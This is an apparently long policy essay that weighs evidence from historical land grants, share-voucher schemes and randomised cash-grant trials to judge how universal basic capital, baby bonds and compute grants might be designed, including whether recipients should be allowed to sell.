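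The United States acquired most of its land in the West by treaty, often under pressure from settlers and promoters. Williams cites one historian who thought people would now regard such treaties as "unconscionable", and another who thought whites often honoured reservations only where they didn't want the land. Far Outliers' *Did Homesteading Cause Dispossession of Indian Lands?* reports that Edwards and his co-authors consider the charge that homesteading caused this dispossession partly right. Native nations had lost much of the land before the first homesteader filed a claim, but the promise of free farms gave the government a reason to take more.

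The residence rule probably helped the government keep the land it took. An absentee buyer in New York could not defend a field in Dakota Territory, so protecting it would have taken soldiers. A district full of farming families was much harder for its former owners to recover. This may explain why Congress wanted people on the land quickly, even though critics have long complained that the rule made settlers farm land before it was worth farming. A use condition can serve the giver as much as the recipient, as Connecticut's residence rule for baby bonds does.

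The grants were therefore free only to the people who received them. The government had agreed to sell the Osage land for the tribe's benefit, so settlers there had to pay. Across the line, settlers paid nothing, and their claims raised no money for the people who had lived there before. The Homestead Act redistributed wealth to settlers of modest means from people whom the country had already made poorer. A modern scheme would also have to take its assets from somebody, but it could take them from richer owners.

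### From land to shares and computers

Most of the reasons homesteaders failed have no bearing on baby bonds or universal basic capital (UBC), because the owner of an index fund doesn't have to move to Montana, survive on borrowed food or fight off grasshoppers. Those reasons matter more for compute. Someone who wants to build a business with granted processing time also needs skills, customers and something to live on in the meantime, much as a settler needed seed and a mule. The Southern Homestead Act suggests that few poor people would take up such a grant if it came with nothing else.

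Georgia is a closer parallel to financial grants. A winner could immediately sell his ticket for several years' wages, which made it roughly equivalent to a large baby bond without restrictions. If recipients today behaved as those winners did, the grants would raise average wealth but not the wealth of the poorest third. Today's recipients might do better because they can leave the money in a fund, while a Georgian in 1832 had few investments available besides land and slaves.

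The Kansas evidence is a reason to worry about requiring recipients to work their assets. The rule favoured people who were good at farming, shortly before the local economy began to need other skills. A grant of compute that required people to run an AI business would likewise favour people with the skills such businesses needed at the time.

The most hopeful results come from the Cherokee and Creek freed people. Those results depended partly on schooling, which in the Creek case led to better-paid jobs. Under full automation, education would no longer raise anyone's wages, so parents could pass on only the asset itself or what it had earned. In Georgia, the lottery winners' sons were no richer than other men's sons within forty years.

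## Do accounts and spending limits change what people do with capital?

Georgia let its lottery winners sell at once, while Congress made homesteaders farm for five years. But the two programmes reached different people in different decades, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the rules. Randomised trials come closer to isolating it. Since the late 1990s, researchers have given accounts, goods or cash to randomly chosen people and compared them with similar people who got nothing or got the same value in another form.

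These trials partly separate three features of baby bonds: the long wait, the spending limits and the single payout.

### An account that nobody can spend yet

Supporters of children's accounts hope that the accounts do some good even before any money is withdrawn. Parents who know that their daughter has a college fund might expect more of her at school, or start saving some of their own money for her.

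The main test is SEED for Oklahoma Kids (SEED OK). Researchers drew a random sample of 2,704 babies born in Oklahoma in 2007 and randomly assigned 1,358 of them to get a college savings account. The state treasurer opened each account with a $1,000 deposit. The state owns the accounts and sends withdrawals directly to colleges, according to *Child Development Accounts and the SEED for Oklahoma Kids Experiment*. Families in this group could also get $100 for opening an account of their own, and for four years those with low or moderate incomes got matching money for their savings. In 2019 the children got a second automatic deposit, which was larger for poorer children.

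By the time the children were about 14, the original $1,000 had grown by roughly 6% a year to about $2,300 (Clancy, Beverly and colleagues, *Financial Facts*, 2022). At 17, the children with accounts had an average of $5,025 for college, nearly three times the control group's average (Huang, Sherraden and colleagues, *Wealth Building and Child Development*, 2026). All the children with accounts had some money in the state's college savings plan, compared with 5% of the control group.

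The state opened the accounts itself, which explains the 100%, so the 5% is more informative about what families do on their own. If the control group's average covers all of its children, the few who had accounts must have averaged well over $30,000 each. A small number of families saved a lot for college in this way, and nearly everyone else saved nothing.

The evidence that the accounts changed behaviour is weaker. It comes from a pre-pandemic survey that 67% of mothers answered, when the children were at most 12. Mothers in the treatment group had 37% higher odds of expecting their child to go to graduate school. They also did slightly more to prepare for college and were more engaged in their children's education, and their children seemed more hopeful and had somewhat fewer behaviour problems. Only the college preparation result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, meaning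 that a difference that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the accounts had no effect. The other results are significant only at the 10% level.

The results all point in the hoped-for direction, which is some evidence of an effect. But SEED OK researchers have tested many outcomes, including the seven measures of parenting stress and practices in *Economic Intervention and Parenting*, and some would pass the looser standard by chance. Huang and colleagues call the effects "significant and lasting", which seems too strong for any effect except the one on the money itself.

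The trial also can't show whether the restrictions on the account mattered. The treatment group got an account, $1,000, savings incentives and letters about all of these, while the control group got none of them. Parents who received $1,000 in cash might have become just as hopeful. The children turned 18 in 2025, so these results cover childhood and don't measure whether more of them finish college.

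### Matched savings in Tulsa

An individual development account (IDA) adds public or charitable money to what a poor household saves, if it spends the total on an approved purpose. A trial in Tulsa, Oklahoma, offered such accounts from 1998 to 2003 to half of about 1,100 low-income people. The programme added two dollars for every dollar saved towards a down payment on a home. It matched up to $750 of savings a year for three years, so someone who saved the full $2,250 would have $6,750. Participants also took classes in managing money.

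The programme's accounts seem to have helped some renters buy homes a few years earlier than they otherwise would have. *Long-Term Impacts of Individual Development Accounts on Homeownership among Baseline Renters* (Grinstein-Weiss, Sherraden and colleagues, 2013) reports that, among people who had been renting in 1998, home ownership rose more by 2003 in the group with accounts. The control group then caught up quickly, and the study found no significant effect by 2009 on how many people owned a home or how long they had owned one.

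An earlier version of the study, *Ten-year impacts of Individual Development Accounts* (2011), found a lasting gain only for people whose income at the start was above the median of $15,840. This is plausible, because a down payment is of little use to someone who can't afford the mortgage, but the researchers tested several subgroups and one may have stood out by chance. People could also use the accounts to save for retirement, with a smaller match. Grinstein-Weiss, Sherraden and colleagues (2015) found that six years after the programme ended, it had not increased people's likelihood of having a retirement account or their balances.

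These results are discouraging for matched savings, but they provide little evidence about the effect of spending conditions, because nobody in the Tulsa study got the same money without the restrictions.

### Goods or cash in Ghana

A trial among very small businesses in Ghana did make that comparison. *Microenterprise Growth and the Flypaper Effect* (Fafchamps, McKenzie and colleagues, 2013) covers 793 firms without paid employees in Accra and nearby Tema, 479 of them run by women. A quarter of the owners received 150 cedis (about $120) in cash to spend as they liked, a quarter received goods worth the same amount, and half got nothing. Owners in the goods group chose anything they wanted for the business, and a research assistant went shopping with them and paid. Most bought stock or raw materials, such as cloth, cooking oil or shampoo, and 24% bought equipment.

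Over the following year, women who received goods earned 35 to 50 cedis more profit a month than the control group, while women who received cash earned at most 5 cedis more, too little to distinguish from zero. For men, the estimated gains were also larger from goods, but the difference could have been chance. In theory the two grants should have had the same effect, because an owner who wanted cash could sell the goods and not replace them. The typical firm bought about 160 cedis of materials a month, so most owners could have used up the grant this way within weeks, but they mostly didn't. Economists call this tendency of money to stay where it is first put a flypaper effect.

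About three years later, the researchers went back and found 86% of the firms. The effect of the goods was about as large as in the first year, and cash still had no effect on women's profits.

Grants of goods raised profits by 77 to 96 cedis a month, but only for the women whose businesses were already doing fairly well, about 40% of the total. Women with smaller businesses, who typically earned about a dollar a day, gained nothing from either kind of grant. In Georgia, too, the poorest third of lottery winners ended up no richer than the losers.

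Most of the cash went to household spending, about half of it on food, and a little went to relatives and friends outside the household. For a woman whose stall could not profitably grow, that may have been the best use of the money. A rule that made her buy stock for the stall would have limited her choices without raising her profits.

Fafchamps and colleagues then asked why the goods stayed in the business when cash often did not. Relatives may demand a share of any cash they see, or owners may struggle to resist spending it. The evidence favours the second explanation, since cash did more for owners with more self-control, though Fafchamps and colleagues call it only suggestive. Under either explanation, the restriction came from giving goods instead of cash. It ended once the goods were bought, and nobody had to check what the owners did later.

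### Payments by stages in Nigeria

Nigeria tried much larger grants with stricter conditions. In 2011, almost 24,000 people entered YouWiN!, a national competition for young entrepreneurs. The organisers offered the best 6,000 applicants a four-day course in writing a business plan. They gave prizes to the highest scorers, then chose more winners by lottery from 1,841 of the other semifinalists. *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (McKenzie, 2017) compares the 729 people assigned to win in this lottery with the 1,112 who were not.

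The average prize was about $50,000, paid in four parts. The first two payments, a little over half of the total, were for setup, equipment and stock. The last two depended on sales and hiring. For example, a firm that had planned to sell 10 million naira of goods in its first year had to be selling at a rate of 2.5 million a year to get the third payment and 4 million to get the fourth. It also had to employ about four people for the third payment and about six for the fourth, with the exact numbers depending on its plan.

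Three years after applying, winners who had planned a new business were 37 percentage points more likely than the control group to be running one, and 23 points more likely to have at least ten workers. Winners who already had a business were 20 points more likely to still be running it. McKenzie followed up in 2016, more than three years after the last payment and during Nigeria's worst economic year in three decades. The new businesses were still 24 points more likely to be operating, and the existing ones were about 10 points more likely. On average, winners employed 2.5 to 3 more people than the control group.

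The programme clearly created firms and jobs, but a capital grant is meant to give the recipient an income, and the evidence on owners' gains is mixed. By 2016, McKenzie could not detect a difference in average profits. A measure that gives less weight to the largest firms does show a gain, probably because more of the winners still had a business.

The success is also hard to attribute to the conditions. The organisers set the targets low, and 97% of winners received all four payments. At the second survey, 78% of the winning firms had more workers than the rules required, so most owners were not hiring just to get paid. McKenzie thinks the main effect came from the capital itself, but says he can't tell whether one payment with no targets would have worked as well.

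The winners were also an unusual group. About two thirds had been to university, and only a small fraction of the original applicants reached the lottery. A universal capital grant could not select people this way.

### Unsupervised grants in Uganda

In 2008, Uganda's government gave money to poor young adults in the north so they could start a trade. They applied in groups of about 22, with a written proposal for spending the grant on training, tools and other start-up costs. Nobody checked what a group did after it received the money. The average grant was $382 a person, about a year's income. Officials chose 265 of the 535 eligible groups by lottery, and researchers surveyed 2,598 applicants.

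Most recipients seem to have done roughly what they had proposed. They were 53 percentage points more likely than the control group to enrol in vocational training. After four years they earned 38% more, according to *The Long-Term Impacts of Grants on Poverty* (Blattman, Fiala and Martinez, 2020). But after nine years the gain in earnings had disappeared, because the control group had found other ways to make money through small businesses and casual work. Recipients still had more durable possessions and were more likely to practise a skilled trade.

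*The (very) long-run impacts of cash grants during a crisis* (Fiala, Rose and colleagues, 2023) reports on a follow-up in 2020, twelve years after the grants and just after a strict lockdown. The table shows how much more recipients earned per month than the control group, in 2008 dollars.

| Years after the grant | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $8.40 | $11.20 | $3.00 |
| 4 | $10.60 | $10.40 | $10.80 |
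| 9 | $2.40 | $1.50 | $4.10 |
| 12 | $7.00 | $9.80 | $2.10 |

After twelve years, recipients' incomes were 22% higher, and the difference came from men, who were also more likely to have work. Recipients had no more food security than the control group, and women had no detectable gains. Fiala and colleagues concluded in *Timing matters*, the version they published in 2025, that long-term results depend partly on the year in which researchers visit. A trade may be worth more when casual work is scarce.

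Chance is another explanation. The nine-year estimate is compatible with effects from a loss of about $7 a month to a gain of about $12, a range that includes the gain at four years. Fiala and colleagues could not rule out that the effects at nine and twelve years were the same. The gain for men may therefore have faded and returned, or it may have lasted throughout.

The Ugandan scheme resembles the one Le Grand and Nissan proposed for Britain, in which trustees would approve a young person's plan, but Uganda did not enforce the proposals it required. Requiring a proposal was enough to get most people into training, and it cost far less than monitoring them would have. Control groups caught up with recipients in Uganda and also in Tulsa, where rules limited what the money could buy.

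### A lump sum or a monthly payment

The largest trial of basic income compares different ways of paying people over time. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor people's phones, began payments in 2018 in two counties of rural Kenya. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, divided 295 villages at random between four arrangements:

- In 44 villages, every adult gets $0.75 a day, in monthly payments, for twelve years.
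- In 80 villages, every adult got the same monthly payments for two years.
- In 71 villages, every adult got about $500 at the start, in two instalments two months apart. This was worth about as much as the two years of payments.
- In 100 villages, nobody got anything.

When the researchers ran their main survey about two years in, adults in the three groups of paid villages had received similar amounts, but only one group expected another ten years of payments.

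Villages that received lump sums had more enterprises, with higher sales, than villages that received the same value in payments over two years. The twelve-year payments raised the total net revenue of village businesses by just over half, and the lump sums raised it by at least as much for a fraction of the eventual cost. People did not work less overall under any arrangement, but many moved from wage work to self-employment.

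Banerjee and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which some people could run a profitable business if they could first buy something expensive. A woman who needs $300 of stock to open a shop can buy it at once with a lump sum. If she instead gets $0.75 a day and saves all of it, she needs 400 days, which is more than half of a two-year programme. Saving up is worthwhile if she has twelve years of payments ahead of her. People in the twelve-year villages were much more likely to turn their instalments into lump sums by joining savings clubs, whose members pay in regularly and take turns to collect the whole pot.

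Monthly payments had other advantages. Mental health improved everywhere, but least in the lump-sum villages, perhaps because people there had put their money at risk and had no more payments coming. Young children's growth improved only with the two-year payments, which also raised food consumption the most. But only the lump-sum villages had more children pass a threshold in the national primary school exam.

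None of these grants had a spending condition. Even so, after two years households had added possessions, savings and business assets (excluding land) worth between a fifth and two fifths of what they received.

The comparisons between the kinds of payment are less certain than the comparisons with unpaid villages, because the trial was too small to detect modest differences between payment types. Two of the five authors are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly. An outside evaluation summarised in *Early findings from the world's largest UBI study* also criticised the trial's reliance on self-reports and questioned how much it can show about basic income for a whole economy. The money came from abroad and equalled about 15% of ordinary spending in the villages, so local shops gained new customers who had not been taxed to fund the payments. A country that funded the grants itself would not get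 this boost from outside money.

A baby bond pays out all at once, like the lump sum, while shares that people may never sell pay dividends over time, more like the twelve-year income. If the owner also can't borrow against the shares, she has to save up for anything expensive, as the Kenyans did.

### Scarce capital and useful work

Returns on investment were very high in these African trials. In Ghana, counting cash and goods together, a grant of 150 cedis raised profits by about 25 cedis a month, a return of more than 15% a month. In Uganda, grants were earning about a third of their value each year when the gains peaked. Returns can be this high because capital is scarce and banks rarely lend to people this poor. Only one in ten of the Ghanaian owners had ever had a formal loan.

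A young adult in Connecticut has no investment with comparable returns. If an index fund earns 5% a year after inflation, she loses much less by spending her grant than a Ghanaian trader did by not buying inventory, so requiring her to invest it also benefits her much less. Spending conditions look most valuable where people have many good investments available but don't make them.

The returns also depended on people's work. In Ghana, "profit" included what the owner earned from her own labour, and a sewing machine made money because she could sew. The Ugandans became carpenters, tailors and hairdressers, and the Nigerian competition was meant to create jobs. None of these skills would provide a living under full automation.

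However, automation might make some grants matter more. In Uganda, the control group caught up with grant recipients through business and casual labour. People without capital in an automated economy could not catch up that way, so the gap between them and those with capital might never close.

The flypaper effect may carry over to a rich country better than the returns do. Some people there would presumably still find it hard to resist spending cash, and shares in an account are less tempting to spend than money in hand. If so, a government could do some good just by paying the grant in shares, even if it let people sell them.

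### Paying young people sooner if they finish school

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, in North Carolina, is an example from a rich country of attaching a behaviour condition to payments. After a casino opened on its reservation in the 1990s, the tribe began sharing the profits among its members. Each adult received about $4,000 a year, according to Equitable Growth's *For kids' future, money does matter*. Adults could spend the money on anything. The tribe held children's shares in trust and released them at 18 to those who had finished high school, while the others had to wait until 21.

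When the payments began, researchers were already following about 1,400 children in the area, a quarter of them Native American. *Parents' incomes and children's outcomes*, by Akee, Copeland and colleagues, could therefore compare Cherokee children with neighbours whose families got no payments, and children who were young when the money started with those who were almost grown up. In the poorest households, an extra $4,000 a year led to one more year of education by age 21 and cut the chance of committing a minor crime at 16 or 17 by 22%.

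To explain the extra schooling, Akee and colleagues emphasise the parents' income, which they think probably helped by making people better parents. The graduation rule may have contributed too, but comparing older and younger children can't show how much. Children who were younger when the payments began lived with the extra income for longer, but they also had more money waiting for them in trust and so a stronger reason to graduate. The fall in crime is harder to attribute to the rule, since it rewarded a diploma and not good conduct, although a teenager who expects a large payment at 18 may also have more to lose by getting into trouble.

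The penalty for dropping out was mild, since a Cherokee dropout got the money three years late, whereas one under Ackerman and Alstott's plan would get only the interest. To measure the rule's effect, the tribe would have had to pay some randomly chosen children at 18 whether or not they had finished school.

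## Should recipients be allowed to sell?

The young Cherokee in North Carolina could spend their money as they liked once they received it. A government that hands out shares instead has to decide whether recipients may sell them. If sales are allowed, the poorest will often sell first because they need cash most, and ownership will drift back to people who can afford to buy. But a ban on sales leaves recipients owning something they can't fully use.

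Growiec and colleagues argue that recipients must not be able to sell shares granted as universal basic capital (UBC) or accumulate other people's. Otherwise, they write, the policy's effect on income inequality "would collapse".

If everyone got an equal stake, and each year 5% of the remaining owners sold theirs and spent the money, only 36% of people would still be owners after 20 years and 13% after 40. If 2% sold each year, the figures would be 67% and 45%.

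Selling does no harm by itself, though. A woman who sells $10,000 of shares at a fair price still has $10,000. Ownership concentrates only if she spends the money or sells for too little. The best argument for a ban is that under full automation she couldn't earn the money back by working, as she might today.

A ban on selling also has drawbacks. Lenders won't accept shares as security if they can't seize and sell them, so the owner can't borrow against her shares. She also can't spread her risk over more companies, or move the money into a house or business that would benefit her more.

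### Land that families could not sell for 25 years

Congress tried a temporary ban on selling land on Native American reservations. The General Allotment Act of 1887, usually called the Dawes Act, divided tribal land into private plots, typically 160 acres for the head of a family. The government held each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the family could farm the land and paid no property tax, but couldn't sell it. After that, the family was to get full title.

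*Property Rights without Transfer Rights* (Dippel, Frye and Leonard, 2020) describes the coalition behind the Act. Reformers wanted to turn Native people into private landowners and protect them from buyers. Speculators and western politicians wanted the land.

Congress began to loosen the trust well before the 25 years were up. From 1902, heirs could sell inherited plots. The Burke Act of 1906 let the secretary of the interior give full title early to anyone he judged "competent", even against the owner's wishes. Dippel and Frye (2019), in *The Effect of Land Allotment on Native American Households*, see this as partly a conditional transfer, meant to reward assimilation. Many of the first owners to get title had applied for it. The Commissioner of Indian Affairs reported that the department received 2,281 applications in the year to September 1908 and approved 2,050, covering about 183,000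 acres. Officials later pressed titles on people who didn't want them.

Full title also made the land taxable. McMillen (2025) describes how owners mortgaged their land to pay the tax, defaulted, and then sold the land or lost it in a tax sale. In 1914 James Fast Horse, of the Pine Ridge reservation in South Dakota, predicted that land with full title "would melt like snow".

Native landholdings fell from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, according to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History*. Only part of that loss bears on whether poor people should be free to sell. Tribes ceded about 60 million of those acres, or the government bought them as "surplus", so no Native family ever held that land as a private plot. Native owners lost another 27 million acres under laws that loosened the federal trust on their plots, and some of them had never asked for title.

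Even so, a firm ban on sale, mortgage and tax seizure would have saved much of those 27 million acres. Shareholders would face less danger from tax, since they usually owe it only when they receive a dividend or sell, but they could still lose their shares to lenders.

### What the ban cost

In 1934 Congress ended allotment and left the remaining trust plots in trust indefinitely. Many reservations are therefore a patchwork of land that the owner can sell and land that the owner can't. Dippel, Frye and Leonard used satellite images to compare about 68,000 such plots.

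In 2012, crops covered 28% of the average plot with full title and 11% of the average trust plot. Most of that gap reflects better land. Among plots in the same two-mile square, where soil and terrain were alike, it shrank to about 4.5 percentage points. Officials may also have given title to better farmers, so the three economists compared plots by when their original owners were born. Younger children had received their plots later, and fewer of them got full title before 1934. This comparison gave a larger effect than the one between neighbours, which suggests that the choice of farmers doesn't explain the gap. Later results from the same project, in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Property rights land use and economic development* (2023), show that plots with full title were 13% more likely to have buildings and had 35% more land in cultivation.

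One cause is credit. A bank can repossess a mobile home but not a house on trust land, and Native Americans have by far the highest rate of mobile-home ownership in the country. The other cause is inheritance. Heirs who can't sell a farm, or mortgage it to buy one another out, have to share it, and their own heirs have to share it in turn. The average trust plot now has 13 claimants. In 1987 one 40-acre tract in the Dakotas had 439, a third of whom received less than five cents a year in rent.

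Dippel and his co-authors estimate very roughly that full title adds between $156,000 and $762,000 to the value of a 160-acre plot. But these results describe the land, not the families who first received it. If a rancher bought a plot at a tax sale in 1920 and it grows wheat today, that plot raises the average for full title, even though the family that lost it gained nothing.

The inheritance problem also wouldn't carry over to shares. If a mother leaves 100 shares to her four children, each can take 25, and none of them needs the others' consent to anything. A company can also build a factory without its shareholders taking out mortgages. But a ban on selling would still prevent owners from borrowing against their shares or spreading their risk.

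### Alaska Native corporations

The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971 barred recipients from selling their shares for 20 years. To settle Native land claims in Alaska, Congress transferred 44 million acres and $962.5 million to new companies, including twelve regional corporations. Roughly 80,000 Alaska Natives became shareholders, usually with 100 shares each in a regional corporation and often 100 more in a village one. During that time, they also could not pledge the shares, and creditors could not seize them.

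The ban was due to end in 1991, and many Alaska Natives feared that outsiders would then buy the corporations and, with them, the land. In early 1988 Congress extended the ban indefinitely but let each corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. No regional corporation has lifted it. More than fifty years after the settlement, Alaska Natives and their descendants still control these companies, a far better record than the Dawes Act's.

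The ban that gives shareholders this security has also contributed to their losses. The economist Steve Colt estimated that the regional corporations lost about $380 million, or 80% of their original cash, in their own business operations between 1973 and 1993. Because the shares couldn't be sold, shareholders couldn't get out at the first signs of trouble, managers had no falling share price to warn them, and nobody could take over a badly run corporation. The owners could do little except vote out the board. The ban can't explain all of the losses, since many of the corporations were new to business and worked in remote places with high costs.

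The Act did spread one kind of risk. Each regional corporation must divide 70% of its timber and mineral revenue among all twelve, in proportion to their numbers of shareholders, so a family whose region had no oil could benefit from another region's oil without trading shares.

People born later were a harder problem, because the original grant went only to those alive on 18 December 1971. A girl born two years after her brother could get no shares even though he had received 100. She couldn't buy any, so she had to wait to inherit them. After the 1988 law, a relative could also give her shares, or existing shareholders could vote to dilute their own holdings by issuing new shares to younger people. A permanent ban on sale therefore needs a rule for newcomers, such as the allotment that each new adult receives in Roemer's coupon scheme.

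### Russian vouchers

Russia, by contrast, allowed recipients to sell. From October 1992 the government gave every citizen, including children, a voucher for shares in state companies, with a face value of 10,000 roubles. About 144 million people collected one. They could bid with it at an auction, use it to buy shares in their own workplace, hand it to an investment fund, or sell it to anyone for cash.

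Russians sold about a quarter to a third of their vouchers for cash. Prices had risen about 26-fold in 1992 and destroyed most people's savings, so many holders needed money immediately, and few could judge what a share in a steelworks was worth. In early 1993 a voucher sold for less than $10. By mid-1994 the price was about $20, but even then all the vouchers together were worth under $3 billion. The vouchers were exchanged for large stakes in thousands of companies, including the gas monopoly Gazprom.

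Many people who didn't sell also ended up with little. Funds collected about 45 million vouchers, and many of those funds later failed or disappeared. The companies' own managers and workers were the best-placed buyers, because most firms chose an option that let them buy 51% of the voting shares at a low price. Joseph Blasi, who now advocates homestead stakes in AI, studied these firms at the time. He and his colleagues found that these insiders held about 65% of the average privatised company in 1994 and 58% in 1996. Workers owned most of those shares, but managers usually had control and could press workers to sell to them or vote with them.

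The vouchers get more blame for Russia's oligarchs than they deserve. Some of the largest fortunes came from a separate scheme in 1995, in which the government pledged stakes in oil and metal companies to banks as collateral for loans it didn't repay. One bank gained control of Norilsk Nickel, a giant mining company, through a $170 million loan. A ban on selling vouchers would have protected people from giving them up for $10 but would not have stopped those deals.

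### Czech vouchers

The Czech scheme shows that control can concentrate even when nobody sells. In 1992, adults in Czechoslovakia could pay 1,035 crowns, about a week's wages, for a booklet of 1,000 investment points. Holders could not legally sell the points, which were registered in their names, but they could use them to bid for shares in particular companies or assign them to a private investment fund.

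Choosing among nearly 1,500 companies was hard, and the funds advertised heavily. The best known, Harvard Capital and Consulting, had no connection with the university. Its founder, Viktor Kožený, promised that after a year and a day he would pay people at least ten times what their booklet had cost. About 8.5 million people took part in the first round and assigned roughly 72% of their points to funds. Banks ran many of the largest funds, and the state still owned big stakes in those banks. A few fund managers thus gained control of much of the country's formerly state-owned industry, although millions of citizens nominally owned it.

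Some managers abused that position by having a company they controlled sell its assets cheaply to a business of their own, which the Czechs called tunnelling. The citizens kept shares in what remained. Small investors couldn't see what was happening, and the law gave them little help. Kožený moved the Harvard funds' assets abroad, and in 2010 a Prague court sentenced him in his absence to ten years in prison for fraud.

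A ban on sale would have done little to prevent this, because the citizens still owned their stakes while managers stripped the companies of their assets. Modern index funds have independent custodians and much stricter rules, so theft on this scale is less likely. But they too hold the voting rights of millions of people, and a scheme that put everyone's capital into them would make their managers very powerful.

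### Donated shares in Trump Accounts

The newest American sale ban is narrower. On 30 September 2026 the Treasury issued a temporary rule that lets donors put shares of a single listed company into Trump Accounts. Lake reports that the gift has to go through a charity or a government and needs the Treasury's approval. *Musk’s SpaceX gift puts Trump Accounts’ stock rules to the test* (Almazora, 2026) reports that families can't refuse the shares and generally can't sell them for five years or until the end of the year in which the child turns 17, whichever comes first. Exceptions cover events such as a delisting, but not a company's worsening finances. A trustee that sells too early has to buy back the same number of shares.

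The Treasury's stated reason for the rule is that donors hope families will "feel that they have a stake in the fate of the corporation". The rule also protects donors, since millions of families selling at once could push down the price of the shares donors keep.

The five-year rule does nothing to stop families from spending the money, because the account already prevents that. If a mother could sell her eight-year-old's SpaceX share, IRS rules would require her to put the proceeds into an approved index fund. The five-year rule therefore blocks the one kind of sale that would reduce the child's financial risk while keeping ownership just as widespread.

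It also fits badly with the rest of the scheme, since the IRS notes that the law otherwise rules out even a fund that tracks a single industry. The Treasury argues that donated shares are different because they are not bought with money from the account. Jane Ditelberg, a tax specialist at the bank Northern Trust, told CNBC that there was "room for a challenge" in court.

A child's risk depends on what else is in the account. The two promised SpaceX shares, together worth about $255 in November, would make up about a fifth of an account that also held the government's $1,000, half of one that otherwise held only the Dells' $250, and all of an otherwise empty one. The children with the least would therefore have the riskiest accounts. But they can't lose more than the gift itself, so the objection is modest while donated shares are an extra. It would be serious if such gifts became the main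 way of giving people capital. Brady also notes that conflict-of-interest rules may forbid some workers' families to hold certain shares, yet parents can't keep those shares out of the account.

### Designs between a free market and a ban

A rule about selling must determine whether recipients can turn their stakes into cash, whether the rich can buy up those stakes, and whether recipients can sell out of a failing company. Several designs differ on these points.

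| Design | Can the owner get cash? | Can rich buyers collect stakes? | Can she leave a failing company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income only, no sale | Only the dividends | No | No |
| Sale only back to the fund | Yes, at the fund's price | No | Yes |
| Lock that ends at a certain age | Once it ends | Once it ends | Once it ends, or earlier if she may switch |
| Units in a diversified fund, no sale | Only the dividends | No | She doesn't need to, since each company is a small part |

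An income right works only if the owner can't sign it away. A lender who can't take the shares may still offer cash now for the next ten years of dividends, so the law would have to void such contracts too.

Selling back to the fund would have helped the Russians who sold their vouchers for less than $10, if the fund had based its price on what the companies were worth. It would also keep the stakes in public hands for later recipients. But the fund would need enough cash to buy them, and if everyone wanted to sell during a crash, it could be forced to sell shares at low prices or suspend payment. Buybacks also wouldn't protect a seller who spent all the proceeds. Limiting each person to selling, say, a tenth of her remaining units a year would give her some money in an emergency and slow the loss. After five years of selling the maximum, she would still have 59% of her units.

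How long a temporary lock lasts depends on who can change its end date. Congress loosened the Dawes trust after 15 years, and officials then granted full title without needing the owner's consent. Congress extended the Alaskan ban after 16 years but let shareholders end it. A lock based on age also protects people mainly while they are children. If wages disappeared, a lock that ended at 18 would expire when people most needed it, because a 19-year-old who sold everything would face decades without capital or earnings.

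Mexico's 1992 land reform is a more gradual model, which the University of Wisconsin–Madison article recommends considering for trust land. At first, farmers could sell or lease their plots only to others in the same community. Those who used the land productively could then get full title and sell to anyone. Farms became larger and more efficient, and people were better off overall. A similar first stage for shares might let people trade only with others who held less than a set amount, which would allow sales without concentrating ownership.

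Diversified units look like the best starting point because they remove most of the good reasons to sell. Someone who owns a small part of a thousand companies has little need to sell her stake in any one of them, and the fund's managers can move money to better uses without asking her. The remaining reason is a need for cash, which a limited right to sell units back to the fund would partly meet. Unlike the lump sums in Kenya, this would not give her enough at once to buy a shop.

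## Is access to public computing power a form of capital ownership?

Supporters of compute grants think they could help someone start a business without selling any shares at all. Whether the recipient would own capital depends on the kind of grant, because the term covers four quite different things:

- A quota is a number of chip-hours or tokens that the recipient can use but not sell.
- A tradable voucher is a quota that she can also sell, as in Altman's universal basic compute.
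- A fixed share of capacity entitles her to, say, a millionth of what a data centre can do for as long as it runs.
- Title makes her the owner of hardware, or of a right to the income it earns.

A simple way to tell capital from a service is to look at what the recipient has left after using the grant for a year. A quota leaves her with only what she made with it, so it is a service in kind, like a bus pass. A voucher is similar, but she can turn it into money, which becomes capital only if she invests it. Legal title is capital on any definition. A share of capacity is also capital if she can rent it out and nobody can take it away, but it is a service if a ministry can cancel it in the next budget.

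### How fast a quota loses value

According to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, the cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, six times faster than the price of compute. This implies that a given amount of raw computation gets roughly 35% cheaper each year, since 13^(1/6) is about 1.53. A quota's resale value therefore depends heavily on whether it promises a fixed amount of computation or a fixed level of AI performance.

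| A quota worth $1,000 today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount of work at a given level of AI performance | $77 | $6 |
| Fixed amount of raw computation | $652 | $425 |

The first row depends on the level of performance. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a given level falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when the level is new, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. A quota for two-year-old performance would still sell for about $213 after twelve months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a fall of 5 to 10 times a year, which would leave $100 to $200. The second row could be too pessimistic during a shortage, and demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026).

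If she could translate 500 contracts with the quota when she received it, she can still translate 500 with it next year. But by then her competitors will be able to produce translations for a thirteenth of the cost, so if she wants to sell hers, customers will probably expect to pay less.

Berggruen and Gardels report Altman's view that a stake in AI's productivity could be worth more than cash. A fixed quota is nearly the opposite of such a stake, because it loses value as AI becomes more productive and the benefit goes to everyone who buys AI. To keep the quota worth having, the government would have to issue a new one every year, which would make it a regular income in the form of access to AI.

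### What a share of a machine earns

A share of capacity does better, because better software lets the same machine do more work. But machines wear out, and newer ones undercut them. Suppose a share of a data centre costs $1,000, the machines last five years, the rent they earn falls by 35% a year, and buyers require a 5% annual return. The share would have to earn about $440 in the first year, after electricity and other running costs. Of that, only $50 is income, and the other $390 makes up for the value the machines have lost.

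If the owner spends all her rent, it falls to $286 in the second year and $79 in the fifth, and then she has nothing. If she puts $390 back into new machines each year, she keeps a $1,000 stake that earns $50 a year, and her machines do more work each year. A ban on selling would not protect her, since she could use up her capital by spending the rent. The operator could reinvest the money before paying her, but then she would own something much like an ordinary company share.

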